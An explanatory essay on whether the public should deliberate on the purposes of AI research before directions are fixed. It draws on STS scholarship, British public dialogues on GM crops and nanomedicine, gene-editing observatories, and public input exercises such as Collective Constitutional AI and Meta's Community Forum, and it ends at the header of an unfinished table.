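# Should the public deliberate on AI's purposes before research directions are fixed?

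## What is upstream deliberation, and why do its advocates want it for AI?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) can serve different ends. A laboratory may aim to build systems that do paid work in place of people, tools that help scientists find medicines and materials, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. These aims overlap, but they compete for the same researchers, computers and money. Most decisions about which aims to pursue are made by the companies that build the largest systems, their investors and government research agencies, and everyone else usually sees the results only as finished products.

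Some scholars hold that the public should have a say sooner, while a technology's purposes and research directions can still change. Many of them work in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. They call early involvement of this kind upstream engagement, from the image of innovation as a river running from the laboratory to the market. Upstream deliberation is the more demanding form, in which participants hear evidence, question specialists and argue with one another before they reach a view.

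For AI, a say could come at any of three stages:

1. Choosing purposes and research directions. A ministry decides whether to spend its AI budget on medical research or on automating its own offices; a company decides to pursue superintelligence.
2. Designing and training a particular system. A developer decides what behaviour to reward in a chatbot, or which languages it should handle well.
3. Releasing and using it. A hospital buys a diagnostic system; a legislature writes rules for facial recognition.

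Upstream engagement belongs to stage 1 and downstream engagement, which mostly concerns risks and rules, to stage 3. At stage 2 the developer has settled on a kind of system but can still change how it behaves. A panel on how a chatbot should answer political questions may therefore influence the product, but not the decision to build chatbots.

### From teaching the public to asking it

*See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the British think tank Demos, is the best-known statement of the case. It starts with how British scientists had dealt with public distrust. In a 1985 report, the Royal Society told scientists that promoting public understanding of science was part of their job. The Society treated distrust as a lack of knowledge that education would cure, a view critics named the "deficit model". Disputes over mad cow disease and genetically modified (GM) crops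 followed anyway. In 2000 a House of Lords report described "a new mood for dialogue", and scientists and officials took up consultations, focus groups and citizens' juries, which are small panels of lay people who question experts over several days.

Wilsdon and Willis welcomed the dialogue but thought it incomplete. Organisers asked the public narrow questions at particular points in the research cycle, and the answers had no clear way to influence research priorities. They argued that the next phase should move engagement upstream.

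Part of their argument is that risk assessment crowds out questions of purpose. When a new technology causes controversy, officials tend to ask whether it is safe, because they have methods for answering that. The pamphlet draws on a Lancaster University comparison of public attitudes to GM and to information technology. Both policymakers and the public asked about risks, but the public also wanted to know what surprises might follow, who would take responsibility for them and whether those people deserved trust. A safety review leaves out "Why this technology? Why not another?" and the question of who will own it and gain from it. Wilsdon and Willis accept risk assessment and think public involvement improves it, but they object to debates that begin with risks and so take the purpose as agreed.

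Wilsdon and Willis's sharpest example is a US National Science Foundation report on combining nanotechnology with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. The report listed "brain-to-brain interaction" among the possible benefits. They asked who had decided that research should pursue such goals, and on what authority, when more than a billion people lacked safe water.

Advocates also argue that by the time a government consults the public, political, economic and organisational commitments may already favour one version of the technology. Critics said this of Britain's 2003 debate on GM crops. The pamphlet's older example is electricity. Thomas Edison's early plants in New York were small and stood alone in homes and offices. Edison lost the contest for investment to Nikola Tesla, and a centralised grid running on alternating current became the norm. Going back to local generation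 would now mean changing planning, land use and building design as well as equipment. The example is good evidence that early choices become hard to reverse, but it does not show whether a public deliberation in the 1880s would have chosen better.

Wilsdon and Willis would leave final decisions to elected politicians, not citizens' juries, but they want the public to help frame the question, because a panel that answers only what experts ask is the deficit model in another form. They think an opinion poll can't provide this help, since people rarely have a ready-made opinion about a new technology. People form their opinions as they encounter the technology and discuss it, so public views and the technology can develop together.

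The pamphlet's main case is nanotechnology, but it already lists AI, with genomics, neuroscience and pervasive computing, among the fields where innovation was accelerating. Its warning about corporate research matters more for AI than it did for publicly funded nanoscience, because companies lead much of the research on AI. Interviews with managers at 12 innovation-based companies had found little awareness of public engagement, and any dialogue tended to come long after the key business decisions. The profit motive, commercial confidentiality and patent law all stood in the way. Wilsdon and Willis argued that companies open to outside ideas innovate better, and that work on social responsibility should reach research departments instead of staying with public relations. This argument appeals to a company's own interest but gives nobody outside the company any power to redirect its research.

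### Preparing for several futures

Asking people about a technology that does not yet exist is difficult in practice. This difficulty is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, built a research programme around the problem. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

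The programme has three parts. Foresight means working out several plausible futures in enough detail for people to discuss them. Guston's centre used the scientific literature to write short scenes about future products, asked researchers to remove the technical errors, and passed the scenes on for discussion in classrooms and elsewhere. Engagement brings lay people and researchers together to exchange information and values. In 2008, for example, the centre convened lay panels at six US sites to consider nanotechnology and human enhancement. Integration places social scientists in the laboratory alongside natural scientists and engineers, where they discuss the social side of research decisions as the work goes on.

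Guston insists that the parts depend on one another. Foresight gives a public panel something to discuss, and the social scientist can then bring the panel's values into the laboratory. Without this integration, the panel's conclusions may never reach the person choosing the next experiment.

Guston also distinguishes anticipation from prediction. Prediction means selecting one future and treating it as what will happen, while anticipation means setting out several and building the ability to cope with any of them. For example, a forecast that machines will outperform people at most jobs by a certain year encourages everyone to adapt to that date. In an anticipatory exercise, participants would consider that future alongside others, such as one in which most AI research goes into tools that make skilled workers more productive, and ask which of them research should help to bring about. In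 *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), Guston acknowledges that the method may not be a complete solution to the problems of governing technology.

Responsible innovation, a framework that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013, has much in common with Guston's programme but adds that the research itself must be able to change. Under this framework, research should be anticipatory, reflexive, inclusive and responsive. Suppose a public funder is considering a five-year programme to build AI agents that can do the whole job of a junior accountant. To be anticipatory, the funder and the research team would describe several ways the programme could turn out, including one in which it succeeds and firms then stop training the juniors who would have become senior accountants. To be reflexive, they would examine their own assumptions, and might notice that their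 main test scores the agent working alone and that nobody had considered scoring an accountant and an agent working together.

Being inclusive would mean bringing in trainees, small-business clients and tax officials before the funder fixes the goal, and letting them question the goal as well as the safeguards. Such exercises most easily fail at being responsive. If the trainees persuade the team that an assistant would serve people better than a replacement, the funder has to be willing to rewrite the programme, move the money or drop the idea. A funder that has already signed the contracts may not meet this condition, however good the discussion is.

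### An observatory that starts from values

The most developed plan for deliberating on purposes first across many countries concerns gene editing. The CRISPR technique lets scientists alter DNA precisely, and changes made to a human embryo can pass to later generations. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject. Its organisers said clinical use on embryos would be irresponsible until it was safe and effective and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate.

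Sheila Jasanoff, an STS scholar at Harvard, and Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University thought the existing debate could not produce such a consensus. In *A Global Observatory for Gene Editing* (2018), they warned that well-meant research could carry humanity towards "a future it has not assented to and might not want". They proposed an international network of scholars and organisations, like those for human rights and climate change. According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, the network would gather scattered information, highlight overlooked perspectives and promote exchange between disciplines and cultures. Society's values and priorities, rather than scientists' research agendas, would drive its deliberations.

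*Building Capacity for a Global Genome Editing Observatory* (Hurlbut, Jasanoff and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest case against letting scientists set the agenda. It reports the views of a group that included prominent geneticists such as George Church. The group argues that if scientific consensus determines which issues are worth debating, the debate loses the moral ideas that societies have worked out over millennia. A consensus on safety alone would also leave out much of what some societies think is at stake. German discussion starts from a constitutional commitment to human dignity, whereas US law confines the drug regulator to safety and efficacy. Even a medically harmless edit could alter what parents and children owe each other. The group wants scientists' views to be considered alongside those of religion, philosophy, law and culture, without automatic priority.

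Jasanoff argues more bluntly in *Ethics First* that the public, not scientists, should deliberate on the purposes of technological progress and decide its limits. She particularly objects to describing technological developments as inevitable, because once people believe that gene editing will reach human embryos whatever they say, they have only the rules left to discuss.

The observatory began work with online meetings in September 2020 and held an international summit in Boston in May 2025. In *A Reset for Bioethics* (Jasanoff, 2025), the organisers repeat the call to stop putting science and technology first and to widen the range of questions. They also ask who benefits from innovation and who bears the risks, and propose to "reimagine" the limits of research, which raises the possibility that some lines of work should not proceed. A companion text, the *Global Observatory for Genome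 Editing Summit Statement* (2025), takes the project beyond gene editing by calling for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity.

Upstream deliberation does not presuppose a ban. Moses, Hurlbut and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Perspectives from the Global Observatory for Genome Editing*, note that some contributors to the summit's journal issue firmly oppose heritable editing while others want wider access to genome editing. It is less clear how far the summit was a public deliberation. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns* reports that scientific presentations were in the minority and that the programme drew on law, religion, disability studies, civil society, the arts and journalism. The Center is an advocacy group that took part and approves of the change, but even on its account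 the speakers were mostly professionals and campaigners. Scientists no longer set the agenda, but a scholarly committee set it rather than citizens.

Several bodies have proposed or built observatories for AI, but most are not meant for upstream deliberation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one that maps national AI policies and trends. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body as a necessary condition for more serious regulation later. An article in the magazine Noema sets out the same plan, which is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and begins with a worldwide database of incidents involving AI systems. The plan rests on the view that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand. The database would show governments what AI systems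 have done, mostly at stage 3, but incident reports cannot answer the question Jasanoff and Hurlbut want asked, which is whether anyone should have built those systems.

Neither Jasanoff nor Hurlbut appears to have proposed an observatory specifically for AI. Their closest proposal is the 2025 charter, which covers emerging technologies in general. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) explicitly model their proposal on the gene-editing plan. They would survey researchers, operators and regulators each year about how they use AI in nuclear work, publish the results, and hold workshops where AI specialists, nuclear specialists and members of the public discuss which uses are acceptable. They also want to question the vision behind the research, which they suspect is a nuclear plant that no longer needs people to keep it safe.

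### The case applied to AI

The best-known recent attempt to apply this thinking to AI is *An ELSI for AI* (Nelson, 2025), a letter in *Science* by Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and STS scholar. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its funders set money aside for research on its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Nelson wants the same for AI, on four principles: ethical research integrated into technical work, steady funding, community engagement and rigorous gathering of evidence.

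Her examples are harms from systems already in use, including a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT and a man who spent more than two days in jail after facial recognition misidentified him. These make a strong case for acting earlier than AI companies have, but they are weaker evidence for deliberating on purposes, since better testing or stricter rules at release might have prevented some of them. The genetic precedent has a similar limit, because the ELSI programme studied the implications of a project whose goal scientists and politicians had already chosen. After 35 years, the programme's effect on policy "remains controversial", according to *Invigorating ELSI* (2025).

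Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, supports Nelson's aim but doubts that it will be easy to achieve. In Making Science Public's *Participation at the core*, she observes that most community engagement on AI still concerns applications and interfaces, while technical experts keep control of the core design. Lay people can picture gene editing as snipping a thread, but few can follow how developers build priorities into a language model by choosing a mathematical objective and adjusting the model step by step to score better on it. Her point applies most strongly at stage 2. A nurse or a bus driver can say whether public money should go towards replacing nurses and bus drivers without understanding the mathematics, so in this respect the choice of purposes may be an easier subject for a public panel.

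Others argue from history and politics. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser draw on early nuclear weapons, biotechnology and the polygraph to argue that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to earn public trust, and that AI needs continuing democratic oversight. This is a broader demand than upstream deliberation, because continuing oversight covers all three stages. The OECD has also adopted the vocabulary of anticipation. Its *Steering AI’s future* (2025) applies the organisation's five-part framework for anticipatory governance to AI.

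### Three reasons for engagement

Advocates often fail to distinguish three reasons for engaging the public, which Wilsdon and Willis label normative, substantive and instrumental. The normative reason is that people are entitled to a say in decisions that will shape their lives. Jasanoff and Hurlbut rely on it when they write of assent. Companies can reply that citizens already elect the governments that regulate them, and that nobody asks the public to approve a new car. That reply is reasonable for an ordinary product, but weaker for a research programme whose stated aim is to replace most human work or to build something more capable than any human, because the result would also affect people who never buy the product.

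The substantive reason is that deliberation improves decisions. Lay people may know things that researchers don't, such as which parts of a job clients value, and they may question assumptions that specialists share. Wilsdon and Willis hold that engagement has to serve this purpose above all. Like the policy scholar Andy Stirling, they think it matters most where scientific uncertainty is deep. This is a claim about consequences, so it needs evidence that deliberation changed a decision for the better.

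Advocates also argue, on instrumental grounds, that upstream deliberation builds trust. Britain's 2004 science strategy endorsed upstream debate partly so that new technologies would not be "held back by public scepticism". *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a report that the Social Science Research Council has circulated, appeals to both entitlement and trust when it warns that AI governance without public participation will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash.

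Advocates who want deliberation to build trust can judge its outcome differently from those who believe the public is entitled to decide. Suppose that citizens deliberate carefully and conclude that a government should not fund research towards superintelligence. This is a failure for an organiser who wanted to build trust in that research, but a success for one who believed that people were entitled to decide, provided the government listens. The reason for deliberating also affects when it should happen. A company that wants trust can consult people about a product shortly before release, but that is too late if people are entitled to help choose what the research is for.

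## Did early deliberation on earlier technologies change the research?

Early public deliberation changed research modestly in a few cases. The best records come from Britain, where the public bodies that award much of the country's research money, called research councils, began consulting the public about new fields after the disputes over mad cow disease and GM crops. In the clearest success, deliberation narrowed one funding call. In other cases, the public's influence was weaker, or hard to separate from the advice experts were already giving.

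### GM crops: a large debate at stage 3

In 2003 the British government held a six-week public debate, "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, reports that about 20,000 people attended open meetings and that the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. As a check on these self-selected participants, the organisers also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population, who met twice and kept diaries of what they learned between meetings.

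The independent board in charge of the debate described a public mood ranging from "caution to doubt" to "hostility and rejection", according to a press report reproduced in GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* reports that people distrusted both the government and the multinational companies, and wanted more research. A representative survey of 1,363 people soon afterwards found milder views, with 36% opposed to GM food, 13% in support and 39% on neither side, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. The meetings had drawn people more hostile than the country as a whole.

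Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues recount that the government had promised to weigh lay views alongside expert advice when it decided whether to allow commercial growing of GM crops. Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had little influence and that ministers set policy on other grounds. In March 2004 ministers accepted one GM maize in principle and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, a split that followed the results of field trials on farmland wildlife. British ministers also had limited power to refuse a crop, because the European Union decided on approvals and a member government needed new evidence of harm to override them.

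Critics said the debate came too late to affect research or commercial commitments. Companies had already developed the crops, the government had been running farm trials since 1998, and campaigners had torn up some of the trial crops. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* adds that the timetable was rushed and that the debate did not explore larger questions, such as whether anyone needed the technology. *Moving engagement "upstream"?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007) reports that many participants in the open meetings already held firm positions.

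This makes "GM Nation?" good evidence against late deliberation but poor evidence for early deliberation. Britain had held a small consensus conference on plant biotechnology in 1994, two years before imports of GM soya set off the public controversy, so holding it early was not enough by itself.

### Choosing a funding call in nanomedicine

In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) was planning a large programme on medical uses of nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The council could concentrate on only one or two areas. Academics, doctors and industry had helped it identify six, and before choosing, it hired a research firm to ask the public about all six.

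Richard Jones, a physicist who advised EPSRC and sat on the dialogue's steering committee, describes the process in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. Groups of 22 lay people met twice in each of four cities (London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea), for a total of eight workshops and, if everyone came back, 88 participants. They read briefing materials, questioned natural and social scientists, and discussed what was good and bad about each area. EPSRC staff attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

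The participants put prevention and early diagnosis first, because people who learn of a disease early can change how they live. They put targeted drug delivery second, because it promised fewer side effects. They had the most doubts about "theranostics", devices that would diagnose a condition and treat it automatically. Jones (2008), in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine*, links these choices to a preference for technologies that give people more control over their own health. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, reported that the participants were lukewarm about using nanotechnology to discover drugs because they expected drug companies to benefit. The remaining areas were surfaces that kill germs and materials that help tissue regrow.

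EPSRC's expert advisory team then recommended the public's top two areas, and the council called for proposals on those. Corbyn put the programme at £15 million, while Jones put it at about £30 million in Soft Machines' *What the public think about nanomedicine*.

Corbyn's headline annoyed EPSRC, and Liam Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, wrote to Times Higher Education to correct the impression that it had closed off a field. He explained that the dialogue had helped to set priorities for one call, alongside advice from researchers and likely users. He said EPSRC would still accept proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit and judge them on quality.

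The workshops seem to have influenced the choice. Scientists had been excited about theranostics, and Jones told Corbyn that the workshops gave EPSRC "something to think about which was not obvious". But nobody knows what the advisory team would have picked without the workshops, and Jones had helped to run them. The choice also covered only a narrow part of stage 1. EPSRC had already decided to spend the money on nanomedicine and experts had drawn up the options, so participants could rank those options but could not ask for the money to be spent on improving health in some other way.

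Jones knew of no other case, in Britain or elsewhere, in which a public consultation had tangibly determined research funding, and he called the process expensive and time-consuming. Jack Stilgoe, then at Demos, thought the real test would be whether the funded projects ended up looking any different. EPSRC planned to give applicants and reviewers a summary of the participants' hopes and concerns.

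### Exercises with a looser link to decisions

In 2006 and 2007, Demos led the Nanodialogues, four experiments with different partners. In one, the Environment Agency asked 13 people from East London about using tiny iron particles to clean polluted land. They met for three days and agreed on 12 recommendations, most of which urged caution, more research and more openness. Irving, Bone and colleagues (2006) concede in *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology and the environment* that the exercise was not fully upstream, since some products were already on sale. The other partners were two research councils, the consumer-goods company Unilever, and the charity Practical Action, which held a workshop on clean water in Zimbabwe.

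In its own case study, which Participedia's *Nanodialogues Public Engagement on Nanotechnology (UK)* draws on, the funder credits the project with changing how the Environment Agency regulated nanoparticles and with informing priorities for £1.5 million of research. The credit for the regulation is doubtful, because two years earlier the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended prohibiting this use of free nanoparticles until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The East London panel agreed with the experts, so the agency may have been following either. In *Democratic technologies?*, Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday (2007) studied six British nanotechnology exercises and listed the connection to institutional decisions among the main difficulties. They wanted every sponsor to state formally what it would and would not take up, and why.

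Two research councils followed in 2010 with a dialogue on synthetic biology, which designs and builds new biological parts and organisms. Participants were much more comfortable with making fuels in closed containers than with releasing engineered organisms into the environment. They also wanted scientists to explain why they were doing the work and how they knew they were right. Doubleday and Teubner (2012), in *Public Dialogue Review*, call this dialogue particularly successful in shaping the councils' strategy and practice. They credit the councils' standing advisory groups on societal issues, whose members interpreted the findings and pressed for action. This is a broader kind of influence than EPSRC's choice of two areas, and harder to check. Doubleday had also taken part in the nanomedicine dialogue, and the review was both about the councils and written for them.

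Later research is more critical. By 2021 the councils had held more than 16 substantial exercises, and Smith, Hartley and colleagues (2021) argue in *Knowing when to talk?* that officials had "domesticated" them. Organisers repeatedly asked small groups what they thought of a single technology, and the groups repeatedly gave the science conditional support and doubted industry's motives. Staff at the biosciences council considered what an exercise on gene editing in plants could add to their decisions, and the council chose not to hold one.

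Deliberation shaped the research more directly in a French case. Scientists at Colmar in Alsace wanted to test GM grapevine roots that might resist a virus. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson, 2010) reports that a broad-based local committee worked with them for seven years and redesigned the trial. Activists who rejected the whole project destroyed the vines in August 2010.

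### SPICE and the cancelled balloon

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project on whether reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the Earth. Its engineers planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk, to learn how such a hose behaves in the wind. The water would not have affected the climate.

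The research councils had already agreed to fund the project, but they made the field test depend on a staged review in which a panel of specialists had to be satisfied on five points. In June 2011 the panel accepted the team's work on safety and legal compliance, but asked for more on communication, the technology's possible future uses and effects, and the views of the public and interested groups. The councils postponed the test that September, while campaign groups were calling for them to abandon it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called it off. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application by two people connected with the project, which raised a conflict of interest. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

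The review therefore delayed the test and made the team face questions about purpose, but it did not cancel the test. The public did not demand the cancellation either. In separate workshops on SPICE, most participants were willing to let the test proceed, although few were comfortable with the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere.

### Whose values should count?

Joyce Tait, who studies innovation in the life sciences, thinks early engagement can do harm. In *The governance of science* (Tait, 2010), she points out that many European governments refused to allow GM crops, although there was no evidence of direct harm from approved crops and considerable evidence of benefit to some farmers. She argues that if public engagement steers research before anyone can weigh risks and benefits, decisions will rest on little solid evidence and will shift with the latest events and media campaigns.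 She also asks when one group's values should restrict everyone else's choices, and proposes rules on the quality and breadth of the evidence that people bring to these discussions.

Defenders answer that values already steer research. Marris and Rose (2010), in *Open Engagement*, observe that research funders inevitably rely on beliefs about which problems matter and what knowledge is worth having. A panel of scientists choosing between diagnosis and drug discovery also makes a value judgement and leaves some people without the research they wanted. Andy Stirling, quoted in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?* (2009), argues that engagement should "open up" the range of options and leave the choice among them to accountable politicians.

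Tait's objection is strongest where deliberation leads to a ban. EPSRC only set a priority, and scientists who wanted to work on theranostics could still apply for other funding. But the case supports Tait's point about early opinion. The 2008 participants feared that theranostics would give people less freedom. Many people with diabetes now rely on a similar idea, devices that read their blood sugar and adjust their insulin automatically, and find that they have more freedom. A panel may understand what people value, such as control over their own lives, but misjudge whether an unfamiliar technology will provide it.

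### Europe adopts the idea, then demotes it

The European Union tried to make this kind of thinking routine by adopting a version of the responsible innovation framework, called Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI), as a theme across Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) noted in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* that the European Commission had given the new label to work it previously called "science in society". They worried that officials and companies would use RRI, as they had used public engagement, to win trust for plans they had already made.

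In practice the Commission divided RRI into headings such as ethics, gender equality, open access, science education and public engagement. A project could do well on most of these without letting anyone question its purpose. The part of Horizon 2020 devoted to science and society had about €460 million, well under 1% of the total. Horizon Europe, which replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021, has no equivalent programme and no separate budget for RRI, though its founding regulation still mentions involving citizens in setting research agendas. Europe's experience provides little evidence about whether deliberation improves research, because scientists could win most Horizon 2020 grants without consulting the public.

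### What the successful cases had in common

Doubleday and Teubner found that the sponsor's behaviour helped explain which dialogues had influence, while the choice of method, such as a jury or a workshop, did not. Influential dialogues were planned early around a specific decision. They also had visible support from senior managers, decision-makers who attended, good oversight and staff who could act on the results.

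The cases add two conditions. The sponsor must control the decision. EPSRC did, but British ministers had only partial control because they were bound by European rules. The sponsor must also be able to choose differently without losing too much. EPSRC had not yet promised its money to anyone, whereas the GM companies had spent years developing their crops.

A public funder of AI research could meet all of these conditions. For example, a research council with money for one large AI programme could present several options to the public, including tools for medical research and systems that automate office work, before it issued a call for proposals. It could also send its own staff to listen.

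Private firms direct most frontier AI research, where the conditions are mostly not met. Managers control the decision but have no duty to consult anyone, and they may have committed large sums to one direction before outsiders hear of it. Stilgoe and colleagues noted in 2014 that most innovation happened in the private sector, while public engagement concentrated on universities and other public bodies. In the Nanodialogues, a rare exception, 28 members of the public and 10 scientists discussed corporate research with Unilever. Participedia lists effects on the Environment Agency and both research councils, but none on Unilever's research.

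Governments could create a decision point where companies do not offer one. The SPICE review worked because the councils could withhold permission for the test. A government could attach a similar review to research grants or to the use of publicly owned computers. That would give the public a say over companies that need the state's help, but not over those that can pay for their own research.

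## Have public exercises on AI reached the choice of research directions?

Most public exercises on AI have asked how a chatbot should behave (stage 2) or which rules should govern systems in use (stage 3). A few have asked what AI should be for, but there is little sign that the answers redirected research. Where participants had a traceable effect, they changed a model's behaviour, a document or a law.

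### Public bodies and institutes

In 2016 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, began a public dialogue on machine learning, in which computers learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. A survey for the project found that only 9% of people had heard the term. Workshop participants discussed uses such as healthcare and driverless cars, and judged each one separately. They asked about purpose, including who was behind a system and who would gain from it, but only for applications that developers were already building. In 2017 the Society's expert group urged funders to support research on making systems fairer and easier to interpret, partly because this would affect public acceptance. Many computer scientists already wanted that research, so it is hard to tell how much the public contributed to the recommendation.

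The consultation on the Montreal Declaration covered broader questions. In 2017 the University of Montreal published a draft based on seven values, and during 2018 more than 500 citizens, specialists and others discussed it in workshops, using scenarios set a few years ahead. The final text has ten principles, including solidarity, prudence and sustainable development, which had not been separate values in the draft. The workshops therefore changed the document, but organisations sign it voluntarily, and no funder had promised to use it to choose projects.

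The British exercise that came closest to asking about purposes was a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. O'Keeffe (2025) describes the study, which involved 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton, in *Making good*. Researchers from each community asked participants what "public good" meant to them before asking where AI might fit in. Participants accepted that AI mattered to the economy, but they saw growth as one part of the public good and doubted that technical fixes would solve social problems. They wanted developers to prioritise problems such as climate change, disease and poverty, and they wanted workers to share the gains from AI through shorter hours.

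Participants disagreed about particular uses. The Brixton group decided that nobody should use AI to make art or diagnose mental illness, while some Southampton musicians already used AI in their work. The 47 participants cannot speak for the country. The institute's staff also drew up the final list of expectations from the three groups' discussions, then asked participants to comment on it. Still, the study shows that people with no technical training can discuss research priorities. EPSRC helped to pay for the wider project, but this study was not tied to a funding call, unlike the public dialogue that informed EPSRC's nanomedicine call in 2008. O'Keeffe concedes that Brixton's participants have very little power over how AI develops technically.

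Sciencewise, the British government's public dialogue programme, has a rule meant to prevent this problem. Weeks (2026), who directs the programme, writes in *Sciencewise* that each dialogue it supports must have clear links to a policy decision and a known audience for the results. Weeks credits a 2012 dialogue with helping Britain legalise, with little controversy, a fertility treatment that uses genetic material from three people. The rule also limits what Sciencewise can ask the public about AI, because no British minister decides whether a company pursues superintelligence.

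Even where ministers have a decision to make, they may frame it narrowly. Sciencewise supported a dialogue on self-driving vehicles in 2018, when the government was already promoting them. Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen argued in *Rejecting acceptance* (2021) that officials focused too much on whether the public would accept the vehicles, while participants also wanted to discuss whom the vehicles would serve.

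### Governments that asked for comments

Governments more often invite written comments. Anyone can send one, but few people do. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three such consultations. The United States received 326 comments on whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers that let anyone who has them run and alter the models. Most people answered only a few of the request's 52 sub-questions. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI and also held roundtables and an online town hall.

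Colombia's consultation came closest to stage 1, because it concerned a national roadmap that set priorities for AI innovation. The science ministry opened it for nine days and heard from 73 people, more than half of them academics. Six days after the deadline, the ministry published the final roadmap, which had the same structure and content as the draft and did not identify any changes as coming from the public. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones.

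Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the three governments was responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which published a reply linking concerns to planned measures and set up a temporary expert group after submissions called for specialist oversight. The European Commission's 2020 consultation on its AI white paper, which preceded the EU's AI Act, asked about research priorities as well as regulation. It drew only about 1,200 contributions, many from companies and other organisations.

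### Training a model on the public's rules

The best-documented company exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. It built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a list of principles, which the company's staff had written. A grader model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then favours responses of that kind.

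Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain how they replaced it. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because such people had been confused in a pilot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, and each person had to vote on 30 before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

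The organisers then removed duplicate, hateful, unclear or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group likely to agree with it. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. They chose that cut-off so the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

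About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each list and kept everything else the same.

The public and standard models scored about equally on tests of language (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, such as disability and physical appearance. Anthropic's post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes this improvement as clear but small. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, Huang and colleagues report a barely significant difference, apparently in the standard model's favour, while the post reports no significant difference. Nobody directly measured how closely either model followed its list.

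The experiment shows that a developer can turn public votes into a working model without making it less capable, but Polis allows only limited deliberation. Participants cast an average of 34 votes each and did not talk to one another or question experts. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, welcomes the results but warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method reduced this danger by requiring each statement to have support in both groups, but it also removed the questions on which people disagreed most. For example, the organisers dropped a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that said roughly the opposite.

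The exercise also left out the choice of purpose. The organisers excluded statements about what the product should be able to do and who should have access to it, because they wanted principles that could guide a chatbot's answers. A participant who thought Anthropic should build something other than a chatbot could not have put that into the constitution.

Some of the public's input reached a product. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The company did not repeat the exercise when it rewrote the whole constitution for the January 2026 version. It says it sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that two of the 15 outside reviewers named were Catholic clergy. The new document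 sets out Anthropic's reasoning at length instead of listing separate principles. That would make the 2023 method harder to reuse, because people can vote on a sentence more easily than on a long argument.

### Meta's forum of 1,545 people

Meta's exercise involved more discussion. Over a weekend in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should deal with users (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Meta ran the forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Participants read briefings with arguments for and against 38 proposals, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. A comparison group of 1,108 people answered the surveys without deliberating.

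The percentages below show participants' support before and after the discussions.

| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
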